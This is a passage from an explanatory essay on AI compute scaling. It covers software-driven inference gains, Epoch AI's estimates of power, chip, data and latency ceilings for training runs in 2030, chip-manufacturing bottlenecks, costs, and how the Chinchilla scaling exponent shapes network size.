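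Tests in 2026 support Fu's claim that software leaves a lot of performance unused, at least when a model is new. The weblog article *DeepSeek-V4* reports measurements by SemiAnalysis of V4 running on B200s. The chips produced about 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt on the day of the model's release and nearly 500,000 six weeks later, because of better software alone. At 2.17 kilowatts per GPU, this is an increase from about 650 to 1,085 tokens per second per chip.

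A comparison of two AMD chips is harder to interpret. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* covers close to 1,000 GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. According to a summary on the forum SemiWiki, AMD's MI355X runs DeepSeek-R1 up to about ten times as fast as the older MI300X. By AMD's specifications, the newer chip has only 1.9 times the 8-bit speed and 1.5 times the memory bandwidth, so most of a tenfold gain must come from software or the test setup. The MI355X also did poorly, according to the same summary, when operators combined several optimizations that leading laboratories use together.

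Fu's point about new clusters matters more for small developers than for the largest. At 40% utilization, 100,000 B200s could do about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. That is about 215 times the training compute for DeepSeek-V3 but only about 1.4 times the estimate for Grok 4. To get far ahead, a developer at the frontier needs a much larger cluster, such as all of Colossus 2.

The lag has a practical cause. Nesov points out in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that when a new type of chip first arrives, there aren't enough of them to serve a flagship model to all users. It makes more sense to use the first chips for reinforcement learning on a model that will be released to the public once the rest have arrived.

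Dettmers and Fu disagree less about the present than their essay titles suggest. In a January debate on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both said that AI agents had become useful enough to change how people work, and Fu gave writing GPU kernels as an example. Dettmers had predicted that companies might turn to Huawei chips to run their models, as DeepSeek now does for part of V4's traffic.

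### The forecast so far

Dettmers's December 2025 forecast was for one or two years ahead, so it is too early to call it wrong. AI systems have clearly kept improving. In January 2026, METR listed a task length of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. By May it had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, although METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

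Such gains don't prove that compute scaling continued. They could come from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or better algorithms, and the training compute of the newest models is mostly secret.

Data centre construction is better evidence, though indirect. At the end of 2023, all the AI data centres in North America had about 3 gigawatts of capacity, according to SemiAnalysis figures used by Epoch AI. The three largest sites on Epoch AI's 2026 list have 2.8 gigawatts between them. Developers have the hardware for larger training runs, but they may be using much of it to serve customers.

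### Four ceilings for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030 under each of four limits. It assumed that runs last two to nine months and that one company can use only part of the total supply.

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
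| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

Taking these together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible. Power would run short first, then chips.

The power estimate starts with about 40 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity in 2024, which might grow to 90 by 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company has a third of that and uses 80% of its share for one training run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts. Epoch AI calculated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 6 gigawatts. That run would be 5,000 times as large as the one for Llama 3.1 405B, which took 27 megawatts, but more efficient chips, 8-bit arithmetic and a longer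 training time would cut the power it needs by a factor of 24.

Chip production was held back by shortages of stacked memory and of capacity for packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. The supply of silicon wafers was not the obstacle, since Nvidia's 2024 production used only about 5% of the suitable capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips. TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity in 2024, and Epoch AI assumed that GPU production would grow by 30% to 100% a year.

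The data estimate starts from roughly 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web, over 30 times the largest known training set in 2024. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained on 30 times as much text should have 30 times as many parameters. Training it takes 900 times the compute, so the web has enough text for a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video might add another 400 trillion tokens.

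A developer can also have a model write its own training text. Epoch AI estimated that producing enough good text would take about as much compute as the training itself. That would double the compute needed but raise the data limit substantially. Models that train mostly on generated text can get worse, so it is uncertain whether this works at this scale, and Epoch AI left it out of the ranges.

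Latency is the least urgent of the four limits. Its estimated range is based on longer runs and larger batches than the simple calculation that gave 2 × 10³¹ FLOP for a three-month run, but the two estimates agree well.

Later estimates by Epoch AI are similar. In a 2025 study with the Electric Power Research Institute, it projected that the largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. In a report for Google DeepMind the same year, it expected runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP on clusters costing more than $100 billion. Epoch AI had expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and the largest passed 1 gigawatt ahead of schedule, in 2026.

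### Which supply runs short first

Electricity is more a problem of time than of money. According to Epoch AI's 2024 figures, a gas power station costs about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 if it captures its carbon emissions. An H100 needs 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so building and running new power stations would add at most about $6,000, or 20%, to the cost of a $30,000 chip. That could rise to 40% by 2030, because the price of a computing operation is falling faster than the energy it uses.

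Money can't easily shorten the wait for grid power. In the US, new transmission lines take about ten years, connecting a new power plant takes about five, and electrical transformers can take two. The country added 250 gigawatts of gas power between 2000 and 2010, so large expansions are possible, but adding more than about 100 gigawatts for AI would be unprecedented.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (March 2026), Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, argued that chip manufacturing was replacing power and data centres as the main bottleneck. He expects that by 2030 the limit will be the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and their supply could cap the world's output of AI chips at about 200 gigawatts a year. Memory is already scarce enough to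 raise the prices of phones and PCs.

At Colossus 2's 790 watts per H100-equivalent, Patel's cap of 200 gigawatts is about 250 million H100-equivalents. If one company used 26% of a year's output for a single three-month run at 40% utilization, it could do about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for 2030. Even a severe shortage of these machines therefore leaves room for a run 400 times as large as Grok 4's.

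Such a run also has to be worth paying for. Epoch AI estimated that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require nearly 20 million H100-equivalents. At $30,000 each, those would cost about $600 billion. If the price of an operation halves every two years between 2024 and 2030, the chips would cost $75 billion, or $105 billion with 40% added for power. Tom's Hardware, using figures from the Financial Times, reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, up from $410 billion in 2025. One of these companies could afford the $105 billion run if it expected a return. The $600 billion run would take most of what all four spend, so the third premise of Dettmers's argument makes a large difference here.

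Power and chip production are likely to limit the largest runs until about 2030, and chips will become the tighter limit if Patel is right. At current growth rates, funding would become the limit soon after that. If the largest cluster kept growing at the same pace, its cost would rise from $105 billion in 2030 to more than $6 trillion in 2034.

### What the exponent changes

Power, chips and money limit the total number of operations, and those limits would be the same if compute grew linearly with network size. The growth exponent determines how large a network fits within them.

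The data ceiling depends on the N² law, which results from training larger networks on more text. Under the Chinchilla rule, the ideal dense network for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP has 41 trillion parameters and is trained on about 820 trillion tokens, more than all the text on the indexed web. A developer who stayed with 500 trillion tokens could still use all the compute by training a network of 67 trillion parameters. That network would be somewhat worse than the ideal one, and each further increase in size would help less. The latency ceiling similarly depends on the law, because training on more text takes more sequential steps.

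Once budgets and factories stop growing so quickly, compute can grow only as fast as chips improve. If operations per dollar double every two years and spending stays constant, the largest affordable network doubles in size every four years under the N² law. At the slower pace of improvement from the V100 to the B200, each doubling takes about six years. Either rate is a small fraction of the current one, but growth could continue until chips approached the energy limit for ordinary digital circuits, which is probably still about a factor of 100 away.
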